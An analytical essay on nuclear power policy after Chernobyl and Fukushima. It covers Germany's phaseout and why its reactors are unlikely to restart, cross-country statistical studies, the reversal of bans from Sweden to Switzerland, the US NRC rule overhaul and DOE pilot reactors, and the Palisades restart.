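The assumption about renewables is a bigger weakness. Grist notes that new wind, solar and hydroelectric output more than filled the gap left by the reactors, but the economists argue that the same renewables would have displaced coal if the reactors had kept running. This is right if Germany would have built as many wind turbines and solar panels anyway, an assumption reflected in the table's equal figures. But the government adopted the phaseout together with other energy laws, and losing the reactors may have strengthened support for renewables. If so, the estimate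 is too high.

The size of the effect is still uncertain. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, a 2025 preprint, estimates that the closures since 2011 caused 5,800 avoidable deaths and 230 million tonnes of avoidable carbon dioxide emissions. The deaths would average about 480 a year over 12 years, less than half the earlier rate.

Both estimates measure the harm from closing reactors, which is different from the harm attributable to Fukushima. At the earlier study's rate of about 21 deaths per TWh, the 69 TWh lost compared with the 2002 law would account for about 1,500 deaths in total, rather than 1,100 every year. The accident is responsible for more deaths only to the extent that the 2010 extension would otherwise have lasted.

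### Why repeal would not reopen the plants

Operators are dismantling Germany's reactors, so repealing the phaseout would not be enough to bring them back. Most safety rules are easier to reverse, because parliament can repeal them and let the old machines run again. The dismantling is a physical form of the regulatory ratchet, in which going back gets harder even if nobody tightens the rule.

After a reactor closes, its owner removes the fuel, cleans the pipes with chemicals and cuts up the equipment inside the reactor vessel. Operators have also blown up cooling towers, including those at Philippsburg in 2020 and Gundremmingen in 2025. Trained staff retire or move to other work. Owners could replace the equipment and staff, so a closure is irreversible only to a degree, but at some point a restart costs as much as a new plant.

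Since 2017, German law has required owners to dismantle closed reactors without delay. Before then, they could choose to seal a reactor and leave it standing for decades. Prompt dismantling lets workers who know the plant help take it apart, and it spares later generations the job. But it also meant that Germany gave up, sooner than necessary, the option of reversing the phaseout.

The operators have little reason to want their reactors back. In 2017 they paid about €24 billion into a public fund, and the state took responsibility for storing their waste. The 2021 settlement ended their legal disputes. A restart would reopen both arrangements, and the owners would risk a later government closing the plants again.

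Suppose, for illustration, that restarting a reactor costs €3 billion and that its future profits are worth €5 billion, unless a later government closes it before it earns anything. The expected profits exceed the cost only if the chance of closure is below 40 per cent, because at 40 per cent they equal €3 billion. German governments changed the closing dates in 2010, 2011 and 2022, so a cautious investor could easily put the chance higher. If further demolition raised the restart cost to €4 billion, the chance would have to be below 20 per cent. The state could guarantee the investment, but that would require a parliamentary majority for nuclear power.

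Coalition politics makes such a majority hard to assemble. Friedrich Merz, a Christian Democrat who became chancellor in May 2025, has criticised the phaseout, but he governs with the Social Democrats, whose party began it. The far-right Alternative for Germany proposed a restart in March 2026, according to CNA's *歐洲能源變局* (2026). Merz's party has ruled out working with it.

### The position in late 2026

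Merz has accepted that the old reactors will stay closed. *More countries are turning to nuclear power* (Leicester, Corbet and Bonaparte, 2026) quotes him as calling the decision irreversible and saying that he regrets it. He said the operators had consistently told him, "We are too far along with demolition."

In June 2026, several former managers of German nuclear plants and other nuclear experts wrote to Merz, arguing that the recently closed reactors could technically run again. They pointed out that plants of German or similar design still operate in countries such as Spain, Switzerland and the Netherlands, so some of the necessary expertise survives. They asked the government to halt dismantling, change the nuclear law, simplify permits and create incentives for investors.

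The letter relied on a report by the Radiant Energy Group and Nuklearia, a German pro-nuclear association. According to World Nuclear News, the report found that up to 14 reactors could be modernised and that this would attract private investors without subsidies if politicians removed the obstacles. It assumed that dismantling would stop and preparations begin in January 2027. *Rückkehr zur Atomkraft*, an opinion piece on the news site news.de, accepts that much is technically possible but argues that a restart would cost more than it was worth.

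The former managers and Merz disagree less than it seems. The letter says that the operators have no interest in restarting under the current rules. It attributes this to the separation of power generation from the electricity grids and the costs this places on customers. It also argues that other investors would come forward if the law changed, but nobody can test that while the ban stands. The estimate of 14 reactors should be treated cautiously because it comes from advocates of a restart, but a claim by operators with little to gain from one is not neutral either.

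Dismantling remains the official policy. On 26 November, the Bundestag's *Bericht zum Rückbau von Atomkraftwerken vorgelegt* (2026) summarised a government report that found operators could meet their dismantling obligations for the next three financial years.

Some of Merz's allies are more interested in small new reactors, but experts in his economics ministry consider these not yet ready for the market, according to ntv's *Reiches Fachleute zweifeln offenbar an Mini-AKW* (2026). Building any new nuclear power station would also require parliament to lift the 2002 ban, which predates the Fukushima accident.

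taz's *Ausstieg aus dem Atomausstieg* (2026) reports that the federal government wants a stake in Urenco, a nuclear fuel company that its German owners, E.ON and RWE, no longer need because of the phaseout. The government's interest is apparently partly military. Calls for a wider change in policy also continue. Euronews' *Kernenergie als Lösung* (2026) reports that in November the expert council of the think tank R21 recommended a larger role for nuclear power. On 4 December, Heatmap News' *Europe’s Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026) described Germany as the big remaining question as several other European countries return to nuclear power.

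## Why countries answered Chernobyl and Fukushima differently

After Fukushima, Germany closed all its reactors, while Japan has restarted 15 of its own. France kept most of its reactors running after both accidents. Italy gave up nuclear power after Chernobyl and rejected a revival after Fukushima. These governments were reacting to the same two accidents, so their different responses help to show how much depended on each country's politics and economy.

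### A safety test at Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine began a safety test on Unit 4 to find out whether the turbine, slowing down after a power cut, could run the cooling pumps until diesel generators took over. The reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet type in which boiling in the cooling channels speeds up the chain reaction, which makes it hard to control at low power. The operators let the power fall too far, then pulled out almost all the control rods to raise it. When they tried to shut the reactor down, the graphite tips of the returning rods briefly made it more reactive. Power surged and the reactor exploded. It had no airtight containment building, and the core burned for about nine days. About 30 people died within a few months. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* cites an estimate of tens of thousands of cancer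 cases across Europe over 80 years, most of them impossible to distinguish from ordinary cases.

Haste may have contributed, because the reactor entered service in December 1983, before engineers had made this pump arrangement work. But Soviet designers had learned of the rods' dangerous effect from tests at another plant in 1983 and had not corrected it. After the accident, engineers modified the other RBMKs, and governments agreed to notify one another of accidents that might spread radiation across borders.

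### Counting reactors before and after

In a preliminary study, *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) compared 34 countries that have built nuclear plants. They estimated how much the yearly growth in the number of operating reactors per country fell after Chernobyl, first without adjustments and then after allowing for income per head or for each country's long-term trend.

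| Change in reactors added per country per year | All 34 countries | 15 democracies | 19 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further adjustment | −0.30 | −0.70 | about 0 |
| Adjusted for income per head | −0.68 | −1.19 | −0.28 |
| Adjusted for each country's trend | −0.61 | −1.01 | −0.30 |

In the study's simplest calculation, growth fell only in the democracies. When the calculation accounts for income or trends, growth also fell in the other countries, though by much less. The study classifies countries by their government in 1985, so South Korea counts as a non-democracy, although it became democratic in 1987 and kept building reactors.

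Makarin and colleagues suggest that fossil-fuel interests used the public's fear to turn democratic governments against nuclear power. They matched donations from fossil-fuel companies with votes in the US Congress on nuclear bills from 1979 to 2014. Members who received more of this money voted against nuclear power more often after Chernobyl, but not before it, and the link was stronger when the vote was close. These companies' donations also rose by about 40 per cent relative to other companies' in the 1985–86 election cycle. That estimate is statistically weak, and almost 16 of the cycle's 24 months had passed before the accident.

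Newspapers that already carried a lot of fossil-fuel advertising published more anti-nuclear articles after the accident, although fossil-fuel companies did not buy more advertising. These results make it plausible that the industry exploited Chernobyl, but they do not show that it stopped any reactors. American utilities had given up ordering reactors years earlier, so Congress had no new orders to block.

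In Britain, Labour MPs openly sponsored by miners' unions each gave about one extra anti-nuclear speech every eight months after Chernobyl, a large increase because the average MP hardly ever gave one. MPs sponsored by other unions showed no such change. But the increase began in 1987 rather than in the weeks after the accident, and 43 per cent of anti-nuclear speeches mentioned coal while only 10 per cent mentioned Chernobyl. The miners had lost a long strike in 1985, and the government wanted nuclear power partly to weaken their unions, so their MPs had another strong reason to oppose it.

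The British government still approved a new reactor, Sizewell B, in March 1987. It shelved plans for three more in 1989, when preparations to privatise the electricity industry revealed how expensive nuclear power was.

### Reactors ordered ten years earlier

The number of operating reactors is a poor measure of an accident's effect, because a reactor that opened in the mid-1980s had usually been decided on in the early or mid-1970s. Suppose utilities start building five reactors a year until 1976 and then stop, and each reactor takes ten years to build. The number in operation will rise by five a year until 1986 and then level off, whether or not the Chernobyl accident happens.

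The United States resembled this example, since new orders had almost stopped by 1978 and utilities cancelled many earlier ones. *The Unseen Fallout* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, takes the levelling-off in Makarin and colleagues' chart as evidence that Chernobyl ended American construction. Cancelled orders explain the levelling-off better. Utilities also opened more than a dozen reactors between the accident and 1990, so growth did not stop as suddenly as the post implies.

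Worldwide, about 20 reactors a year started up in the 15 years before Chernobyl, but five years after it the rate had fallen to about four a year. Scientific American attributes the drop partly to fear, but also to high construction costs and slower growth in demand. In 1974 the US government expected the country to need as much electricity by 2016 as 3,000 large reactors could produce. In 2016 it used as much as about 500 could produce.

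An accident can still have an immediate effect by delaying plants that are nearly ready. The Philippines never started its finished Bataan reactor, partly because of Chernobyl and partly because of corruption allegations. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023), an earlier version of the research, found that construction delays increased in democracies. Chernobyl therefore probably caused some of the decline after 1986, but comparing the number of operating reactors before and after the accident cannot show how much.

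This uncertainty also affects the study's estimate that 318 million years of life were lost to air pollution. Makarin and colleagues multiplied the fall of 0.301 reactors a year by 34 countries and 38 years, which gives 389 fewer reactors. They used satellite measurements of air near nuclear plants to estimate that each new plant saves about 816,000 years of life. Multiplying that by 389 gives roughly the published total.

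But the first number is for reactors and the second is for whole plants, which often have several reactors. If plants average two reactors, the total halves to about 159 million. The calculation also more than doubles the 363 reactors of 1985, although demand was growing more slowly by then. Makarin and colleagues themselves warn against taking the figure literally.

### Two other statistical studies

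Csereklyei (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy*, studied the capacity of reactors under construction in 31 countries from 1965 to 2009. This measure is better than counting operating reactors because it falls as soon as a project is cancelled, whereas the cancelled reactor might not have started operating for years. She found that Chernobyl reduced construction worldwide, but that Three Mile Island and a 1969 accident at Lucens, a small Swiss reactor, had no worldwide effect.

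In some regions the effect of Chernobyl wore off after ten to thirty years. Finland, for example, halted its plans after the accident but began building a new reactor in 2005. Csereklyei also found that countries already building reactors tended to continue, and that growing energy consumption encouraged construction.

Her result is better evidence of an effect than the number of operating reactors, but the two causes remain hard to separate. She notes that construction starts had been falling worldwide since 1977. Capacity under construction would therefore have shrunk in the 1980s anyway, as companies finished the reactors of the earlier boom. She also cites Fuhrmann (2012), which did find a significant effect from Three Mile Island, so the answer depends on the method.

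*Failing the formative phase* (Brutschin, Cherp and Jewell, 2021) examined when countries first connected a large commercial reactor to the grid, using data on 79 countries from 1950 to 2018. Accidents had only a minor effect. Countries were more likely to adopt nuclear power if they had large economies, fast-growing demand for electricity, a need to import energy and close ties to a country that sold reactors. By the early 1990s, few countries without nuclear power had both the demand and the means to build it. The study covers only countries' first reactors, so it cannot show why some countries later closed theirs.

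Together, these studies suggest that Chernobyl slowed reactor construction in much of Europe for a decade or more but had little effect on it in the United States. The Soviet Union also abandoned many planned and half-built reactors, as political reform made protest easier and the economy deteriorated.

### From Italy's referendums to China's pause

**Italy** voted on three nuclear questions in November 1987. One was whether to remove the government's power to impose a site on an unwilling town. None was directly about closing the plants, but more than 70 per cent of voters took the anti-nuclear side on each, and the last reactors closed in 1990. Silvio Berlusconi's government later planned new ones, which 94 per cent of voters rejected in June 2011, three months after Fukushima. The result counted only if at least half the electorate voted. About 55 per cent did, probably in part because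 the same ballot included questions on water privatisation and ministers' legal privileges.

**Switzerland** treated old and new plants differently. In 1990 its voters approved a ten-year ban on new plants but refused to close those already running. After Fukushima, the government decided not to replace the country's five reactors. Voters rejected fixed closing dates in 2016, and in 2017 they approved a law that banned new plants but let existing ones run for as long as they were safe. The Italian and Swiss governments have both since moved to loosen their bans.

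**France** had 43 reactors in 1985. Leicester and colleagues report that it now has 57, which supply nearly 70 per cent of its electricity. Its support for nuclear power weakened somewhat after Fukushima. A 2015 law aimed to cut nuclear power's share to half, and two old reactors closed in 2020. France also connected no new reactor to the grid between 1999 and 2024. This flat total could look like a reaction to an accident, but France stopped adding reactors mainly because it already had plenty of capacity.

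**Ukraine** kept running Chernobyl's other three reactors after the accident, and the last closed in December 2000. Huge anti-nuclear protests in 1989 drew much of their strength from opposition to Soviet rule, according to The Nation's *30 Years After the Chernobyl Meltdown*. After independence, Ukraine badly needed electricity, and nuclear power now supplies about half of the country's electricity. The Kennan Institute observes that countries nearer to Chernobyl seem less affected by its memory than some further away.

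Russia was still operating several RBMKs in 2026, modified to correct the faults exposed by the Chernobyl accident. Lithuania closed its two because the European Union made closure a condition of membership.

**China** stopped approving new plants five days after the Fukushima earthquake and ordered safety checks, while work continued on most reactors already under construction. It resumed approvals 19 months later, in October 2012, but limited new projects to the coast. By April 2026 it had 61 reactors operating and nearly 40 under construction.

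### Japan's long restart

Japan had 54 reactors before the accident at Fukushima. The prime minister asked the owner of the Hamaoka plant to stop its reactors in May 2011, and the others stopped one by one for routine inspections rather than under one order covering the whole fleet. By custom, owners seek the consent of local governments before restarting a reactor, and after the accident few would give it. The last reactor stopped in May 2012, leaving Japan without nuclear power for the first time in 42 years. Two reactors at Ohi ran from July 2012 to September 2013, and then none ran until August 2015.

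Japan's old regulator had belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In September 2012 the independent Nuclear Regulation Authority replaced it, and in July 2013 the authority introduced much stricter standards that every existing reactor also had to meet. Owners had to prepare for larger earthquakes and tsunamis, protect backup power from flooding and show that no active fault ran beneath important buildings. They also had to build a separate emergency control centre from which staff could cool the reactor after a terrorist attack.

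The fleet shrank as owners decided that some reactors were not worth upgrading. By January 2026, 33 remained operable, according to Insurance Journal's *Japan’s TEPCO Restarts Nuclear Reactor for First Time Since Fukushima Disaster* (2026). The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Japan* lists 25 applications to restart existing reactors. By late 2026, 15 reactors had restarted, just over a quarter of the original fleet. JAIF, an industry body, puts their combined capacity at 14.6 gigawatts. Twelve of the 15 are pressurised water reactors. The first boiling water reactor, the type used at Fukushima, did not restart until 2024.

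The new standards explain only part of the delay. The regulator cleared Units 6 and 7 at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, a large TEPCO plant, in December 2017, but the governor of the prefecture approved their restart only in November 2025, according to ANS's *Japan set to restart Kashiwazaki-Kariwa* (2025). Between those dates, the regulator barred the plant from operating for more than two and a half years because of security failures. Unit 6 restarted in January 2026. Courts also stopped several reactors elsewhere that had met the new standards.

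Other plants had physical problems. The regulator rejected Tsuruga 2 because of a possible active fault beneath it. At Tokai 2, builders found gaps in the concrete of a new seawall, and the owner had to change the design. In October 2026 the owner postponed the end of the safety work from December 2026 to February 2029, according to 日本時事新聞's *東海第二原発の安全対策工事、終了を2029年2月に延期 防潮堤の設計変更で2年2か月遅れ* (2026). The anti-terrorism centre at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa will delay Unit 7 by more than a year, according to Haberler's *Japonya'da Kaşiwazaki-Kariwa 7. reaktörün faaliyeti bir yıldan fazla gecikecek* (2026).

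The Hamaoka plant gives the regulator good reason to be cautious. In January 2026 it emerged that the plant's owner, Chubu Electric, had falsified data on earthquake resistance. *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026) adds that the company tried to hide data after the investigation began. Its president and chairman resigned in September, and the company withdrew its application to restart two reactors.

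The regulator has also twice extended the deadline for one requirement. The 2013 standards gave owners five years, until July 2018, to finish an anti-terrorism centre. The regulator later started the five years from the approval of each reactor's construction plans, and in August 2026 it announced that they would run from the start of operation instead. The latest change allowed the recently restarted Onagawa 2 to avoid another shutdown in December (Ziegler 2026, *Japan verlängert die Fristen für Anti-Terror-Anlagen in Atomkraftwerken*). Owners must still build the centres, so this is only a small exception to the regulatory ratchet.

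### Deaths from dearer electricity

Japanese utilities replaced the lost nuclear output mainly with imported fossil fuels, and electricity prices rose. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) found that people then used less electricity and more of them died in very cold weather. The paper estimated about 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 large cities with 28 per cent of Japan's population.

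In a summary of this work, Neidell and colleagues compare the deaths with the accident's toll of 1,362, which includes 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation. The estimate for the cities alone is slightly lower than this toll. Scaling it up to the whole country gives about 4,600 deaths, more than three times the toll. But people elsewhere may heat their homes differently or live in a different climate, so the national figure is much less certain. A later version of the abstract omits the comparison.

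Prices rose not only because of the shutdown but also because oil and gas were expensive in those years and the yen fell sharply in 2013. The government was also asking people to save electricity, and some may have turned down their heating for that reason rather than because of the price.

The comparison also leaves out the main benefit of the shutdown, a lower risk of another accident. Closing reactors could not save people who had already died because of Fukushima, so the deaths from higher prices should be compared with those another accident might have caused while reactors ran without the new protections. That number is probably small for a few years of operation, but nobody knew in 2011 how many other plants had a weakness like Fukushima's. The estimate also excludes deaths from the extra air pollution, which would count against the shutdown. The study therefore shows that a long stoppage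 can kill people, but not that Japan should have kept every reactor running.

### What explains the differences

The following comparison uses approximate shares of electricity from just before the accident in question.

| Country | Nuclear share | Owners of the plants | National vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 1986 | 4% | State | Yes | Closed all |
| France, 1986 | 70% | State | No | Kept its fleet |
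| Switzerland, 2011 | 40% | Mostly public | Yes | Banned new plants, kept old ones |
| Germany, 2011 | 22% | Mostly private | No | Closed all by 2023 |
| Japan, 2011 | 30% | Private | No | Stopped all, restarted 15 |
| China, 2011 | 2% | State | No | Paused, then expanded |

State ownership explains little of the difference, since Italy and France responded differently even though both had state-owned utilities in 1986. It lets a determined government build plants without persuading private investors, as in China, but it also makes closing them easier because there are no private owners to compensate, as there were in Germany.

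Dependence on imported energy doesn't reliably predict a country's response either. Italy, France and Japan all had little fuel of their own, yet Italy closed its plants. Whether imports suddenly become expensive or unreliable probably matters more than how much a country imports.

Referendums can turn a brief shift in public opinion into a lasting rule. Italians voted against nuclear power three months after Fukushima, while the Swiss had more than five years to think before they rejected fixed closing dates for their reactors. But a country can abandon nuclear power without a referendum, as Germany did.

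Competition between parties explains more of the difference. *The Electoral Consequences of Nuclear Fallout* (Mehic, 2020) compared Swedish municipalities that received different amounts of radioactive caesium from Chernobyl. After controlling for earlier views on nuclear power, it found that voters in more contaminated places were more likely to support the anti-nuclear Greens, who entered parliament in 1988. In Germany, too, a strong Green party could take votes and seats from its rivals. In France, the main parties on the left and right supported nuclear power and the two-round electoral system gave the Greens few seats, so voters worried about nuclear power had less influence than in Germany.

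Regulators' independence seems to affect how long a stoppage lasts more than whether a country abandons a technology. China's government could end its pause when it chose, whereas Japan's regulator had to review each plant. Germany's government closed the country's reactors even though its own technical experts had found them better protected than Fukushima's.

The stage of a country's nuclear industry probably matters most. Italy could replace its few reactors fairly easily, while France would have had to replace most of its electricity supply. China had few reactors in 2011 but many under construction and rapidly growing demand. Switzerland had ageing plants and little need for more, so it gave up little at the time by banning new ones. Csereklyei found that countries already building reactors tended to continue, which fits this pattern.

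The difference between Germany's and Japan's responses is harder to explain this way, because both countries relied on nuclear power for about a quarter of their electricity and neither had fast-growing demand. Germany had plenty of coal and could trade electricity with its neighbours, while Japan imported nearly all its fuel and had no grid connection to any other country. Politics then widened the difference. All the large German parties accepted the phaseout in 2011, but Japanese voters returned the pro-nuclear Liberal Democrats to power in December 2012.

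## How nuclear restrictions were loosened in the 2020s

Several governments have loosened nuclear restrictions since 2022. This rules out the strictest version of the regulatory ratchet, in which rules never loosen, but rules may still loosen much more slowly than they tighten. Italians voted against nuclear power about 18 months after Chernobyl, and their parliament first opened the way for its return almost 22 years later, in July 2009. In that time, a country can lose most of the people who know how to build a reactor. A second referendum blocked the return in 2011, and parliament did not open the way again until September 2026.

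### Bans and phaseouts from Sweden to Taiwan

| Place | Restriction | Reversal | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Phaseout policy, 2017 | New government dropped it in 2022 | New reactors under construction |
| Sweden | Phaseout after a 1980 referendum | Replacement reactors allowed from 2011; limits on number and location removed in 2024 | In force |
| Belgium | Phaseout law, 2003 | Parliament repealed it in May 2025 | In force; two of seven reactors extended to 2035 |
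| Taiwan | Closure after 40 years | Legislature allowed 20-year extensions in May 2025 | In force, but the last reactor closed days later |
| Italy | Referendums in 1987 and 2011 | Parliament allowed new plants in 2009, until the second referendum; it passed a new law on 23 September 2026 | Detailed rules still to come |
| Switzerland | Ban on new plants, 2017 | Parliament voted to lift it in June 2026 | Ban stands until a referendum on 28 February 2027 |

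Accidents contributed to these restrictions to different degrees. Sweden held its referendum a year after Three Mile Island. Belgium passed its phaseout almost 17 years after Chernobyl, when Green parties were in government, so its repeal is weaker evidence of how long an accident's effects last.

Italy's Senate passed a new nuclear law by 81 votes to 51, Zampano (2026) reports in *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy*. The law is weaker than the headlines suggested, because it only sets out principles and gives the government 12 months to write rules on construction, operation, dismantling and waste. Pagella Politica's *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato* (2026) explains that it approves no power station and chooses no site. The government wants small modular reactors, which manufacturers would build largely in factories, and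 the first one is years away.

Switzerland's parliament backed new reactors on 18 June, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss parliament reopens door to nuclear power* (2026). Opponents then collected more than 131,800 signatures to force a referendum, over twice the number they needed (Le News, *Swiss parties submit referendum to preserve ban on new nuclear power plants*, 2026). Swissinfo's *Switzerland to vote on nuclear power, foie gras and naturalisation* lists the Greens, the Social Democrats and the Liberal Greens among the opponents. If voters lift the ban on new plants, it will have lasted less than ten years. Switzerland adopted the ban six years after Fukushima, so lifting it would have taken only a little longer than adopting it.

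In Belgium and Taiwan, the change came too late for most of the existing reactors. Two Belgian reactors closed in the autumn after the repeal because their owner had long planned to close them. Taiwan's last reactor shut down four days after the legislature voted to allow extensions. In an August 2025 referendum, a large majority of voters supported restarting it, but turnout was too low for the result to count. Germany has not reversed its law. Even when a single vote repeals a restriction, recovering the reactors it closed may take decades or never happen.

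### The rewriting of American rules

In the United States, which never banned new reactors, loosening means changing how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews them. Congress began with the ADVANCE Act of July 2024, which the Senate passed 88 to 2. The act told the NRC to add to its mission that regulation should not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear power. It also cut fees for developers of advanced reactors and set a faster timetable for some applications at existing nuclear sites.

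President Trump went much further on 23 May 2025 with Executive Order 14300. He told the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to revise its regulations and guidance wholesale. Martucci (2026), in *A ‘wholesale revision’ of US nuclear rules is on the table*, reports that the commission has since begun several dozen sets of rule changes, with a deadline at the end of 2026. The main ones have reached different legal stages:

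| Change | Date | Legal form |
|---|---|---|
| ADVANCE Act | July 2024 | Act of Congress |
| Executive Order 14300 | May 2025 | Presidential order |
| Licensing overhaul, 553 pages | Mid-2026 | Proposed rule |
| Changes to operating and design requirements, 339 pages | September 2026 | Proposed rule |
| New radiation protection standard | 2026 | Proposed rule |
| Reuse of government reactor tests | 22 October 2026 | Final rule |
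| Narrower role for the expert safety committee | 12 November 2026 | Direct final rule, not yet in force |

*NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes the largest document, a 553-page proposal, as possibly the most consequential change to reactor licensing in a generation. Another proposal, at 339 pages, would relax earthquake requirements, give plants more freedom in staffing control rooms, remove the expiry date from approvals of standard designs and reduce reporting of non-emergency events. The reporting change deserves particular care because similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants before Three Mile Island, and nobody had put the reports together. Dropping only trivial reports would do little harm, but it is hard to know in advance which ones are trivial.

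Martucci calls the proposal on radiation particularly controversial. The present standard requires a plant to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA. This means making every reasonable effort to go below the legal limit, which is generally 5,000 millirem a year for a nuclear worker. Suppose a plant's workers receive 500 millirem, a tenth of the limit. If the company could cut the dose to 400 at reasonable cost, ALARA requires it to do so. The next year, the company must consider whether it can reasonably reach 300. Because the standard has no fixed end point, critics regard the rule itself as a ratchet.

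The NRC wants to replace ALARA with fixed requirements well below the levels with known health effects. The weakness of this approach is that lower doses may cause harm that has not been detected. Cancer is so common that the effect of a small dose is hard to detect even in very large studies, so regulators have usually assumed that risk is proportional to dose and that even small doses carry some risk. If that assumption is right, ALARA prevents a small number of deaths, and the dispute is over whether preventing them justifies the cost.

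The November change concerns the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the outside experts who review the safety case for a reactor. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reproduces the NRC's announcement that the committee will concentrate on novel designs and important safety issues. The change is a direct final rule, which skips the usual proposal stage. It takes effect 75 days after publication, in late January 2027 at the earliest, unless the NRC receives significant objections. The committee's chairman supports it. Concentrating experts on new designs is sensible, but a committee that reviews only what looks novel could miss a problem like the software that brought down two 737 MAXs, which looked like a modest extension of an old system.

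### Testing reactors outside the NRC

Under another presidential order of May 2025, the Department of Energy already authorises private developers' civilian test reactors itself, without an NRC licence, through its Reactor Pilot Program. Trump wanted at least three of these reactors critical by 4 July 2026.

The first was the Mark-0, which the company Antares built at Idaho National Laboratory. It reached criticality on 4 June. The Department of Energy called it the first new privately developed American reactor not cooled by ordinary water to do so in more than four decades, and said the test confirmed that the reactor could operate safely. That overstates the result, because the test took place at "zero power", meaning the chain reaction was so weak that it produced almost no heat. Such a test checks the physics of the core but cannot show that the reactor would stay cool after running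 at full power. Inadequate cooling melted the fuel at Three Mile Island and Fukushima.

Others have moved more slowly. World Nuclear News' *Last Energy's Texas micro-modular reactor clears safety analysis* (2026) sets out the stages for a reactor that Last Energy is developing at a university campus in Texas:

1. The department chose the company for the pilot in August 2025.
2. It approved a preliminary safety analysis in May 2026.
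3. By 8 October 2026 it had approved the final safety analysis, which documents in detail how staff will run the reactor safely.
4. A readiness review comes next, and then permission to start.

Radiant received its permission to start only on 4 December, so both companies missed the July deadline.

The first three stages took Last Energy about 14 months. The NRC took 10 months to review the construction permit for one of Kairos Power's test reactors, although Kairos also needs an operating licence. The pilot therefore probably saves less time than its supporters imply, perhaps a year or so for a simple design.

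It is harder to judge whether the department's review is weaker, partly because less of it is public. NPR reported in January 2026 that the department had rewritten its internal safety orders for the pilot, removing hundreds of pages of requirements, and had shared the new orders with the companies before the public. The department also promotes the reactors it authorises, as the Atomic Energy Commission did when it was responsible for SL-1. But test reactors are small, and an accident at one would expose far fewer people than an accident at a power station.

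The pilot matters most for its effect on later commercial licensing. The NRC still licenses commercial reactors, but its rule of 22 October lets applicants rely on analyses and test data from the Department of Energy or the military (Patel, 2026, *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data*). The rule takes effect 30 days after publication. Trump's order had gone further, telling the NRC to consider only risks from the new commercial use and not to revisit those the other departments had addressed. The NRC requires applicants to show how the earlier approval meets NRC rules, and to account for any change in the design, its hazards, its site or the assumptions behind its safety case.

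Those conditions are important because earlier tests have misled engineers before. Boeing relied partly on tests of a smaller tailplane to approve the one that broke off a 707 at Lusaka. Last Energy's pilot reactor will have the same full-scale core as the company's 20-megawatt commercial plant but will run at lower power. Its results should be good evidence about the core but weaker evidence about how the commercial plant sheds heat. The rule saves applicants from repeating useful work if the NRC enforces its conditions, but if the NRC follows the president's wording instead, a mistake by the Department of Energy could be carried over to a fleet of commercial reactors.

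### Palisades and Three Mile Island Unit 1

Three American companies are trying to reopen closed reactors. According to the Associated Press article *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026), no commercial reactor is known to have resumed generating electricity after decommissioning began. The Department of Energy is lending up to $4.4 billion for the three restarts, which would provide 2.25 gigawatts. The plants had closed largely because their electricity was too expensive, so the restarts reverse a commercial decision rather than a safety rule.

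Palisades, on Lake Michigan, is the furthest along in reopening. Its previous owner closed it in May 2022 and sold it to Holtec, a nuclear equipment company, for dismantling. Holtec had not yet done anything irreversible when it decided to reopen the plant, which is the main practical difference from Germany's reactors.

Holtec has had several setbacks. In 2025 a contractor fell into the water-filled cavity above the reactor and swallowed some of the water, but the injuries were minor. Nine of 15 candidates failed the NRC's operator examination in the summer of 2026. Workers started loading fuel on 30 August, but one fuel assembly tilted after the loading machine released it. Holtec announced on 21 September that it had stopped loading. It had a machine built in two weeks to retrieve the assembly. The NRC approved the machine's use in mid-October (gHale, 2026, *Plan OK’d to Move Tilted Nuclear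 Fuel Assembly*).

On 13 October the NRC also warned Holtec about a "chilled work environment", one in which employees hesitate to report safety concerns. The findings in the NRC's letter and inspection report, *Palisades Nuclear Plant* (2026), are narrower than some of the news coverage suggested. Inspectors found that most staff felt free to speak up, but that employees in two departments, supply chain and quality assurance, feared retaliation for using some of the channels for raising concerns. The inspectors found no violations, and the NRC remained confident that the problem would not harm the restart. However, it said the plant's managers had already had information pointing to trouble and had failed to fix it. It asked Holtec to arrange an independent assessment and to submit a plan for it within 30 days.

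nuclear-news' *Fall, fuel rod mishap and failed exams plague US nuclear revival effort* (2026), a repost of a Financial Times article, presents the warning as following the fall and the tilted fuel. The fuel accident cannot have prompted the inspection, which began on 20 July, almost six weeks before loading started. The two departments are worrying for a different reason. Their staff buy parts for a plant that opened in 1971 and check that the parts and the work meet requirements, so they are among the people most likely to notice a hidden defect.

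The NRC repeatedly exempted the restart from its limits on working hours, which is further evidence of pressure on the workforce. NRC staff noted that fatigue is cumulative and said Holtec had promised increasingly strong measures against it. In June 2026 the NRC replaced the series of short exemptions with one lasting until nine days before fuel loading. Separately, NRC inspectors found two violations of very low safety significance after an inspection by radiation specialists in February and March. Holtec has a contract to start supplying power by March 2027, but denies that it has rushed.

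Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours nuclear power, told the Financial Times that oversight seemed to be working at Palisades. The evidence mostly supports him. The NRC refused licences to the nine candidates who failed, reviewed the plan for the tilted fuel and found the frightened employees before the reactor started. Several of these checks came from the reforms after Three Mile Island, which is a good reason to be careful about what the current overhaul weakens.

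World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026) reports that workers had loaded all 204 fuel assemblies and closed the reactor vessel by 30 November. Holtec must still finish testing the safety systems, heat the reactor to its normal temperature and pressure, and start the chain reaction.

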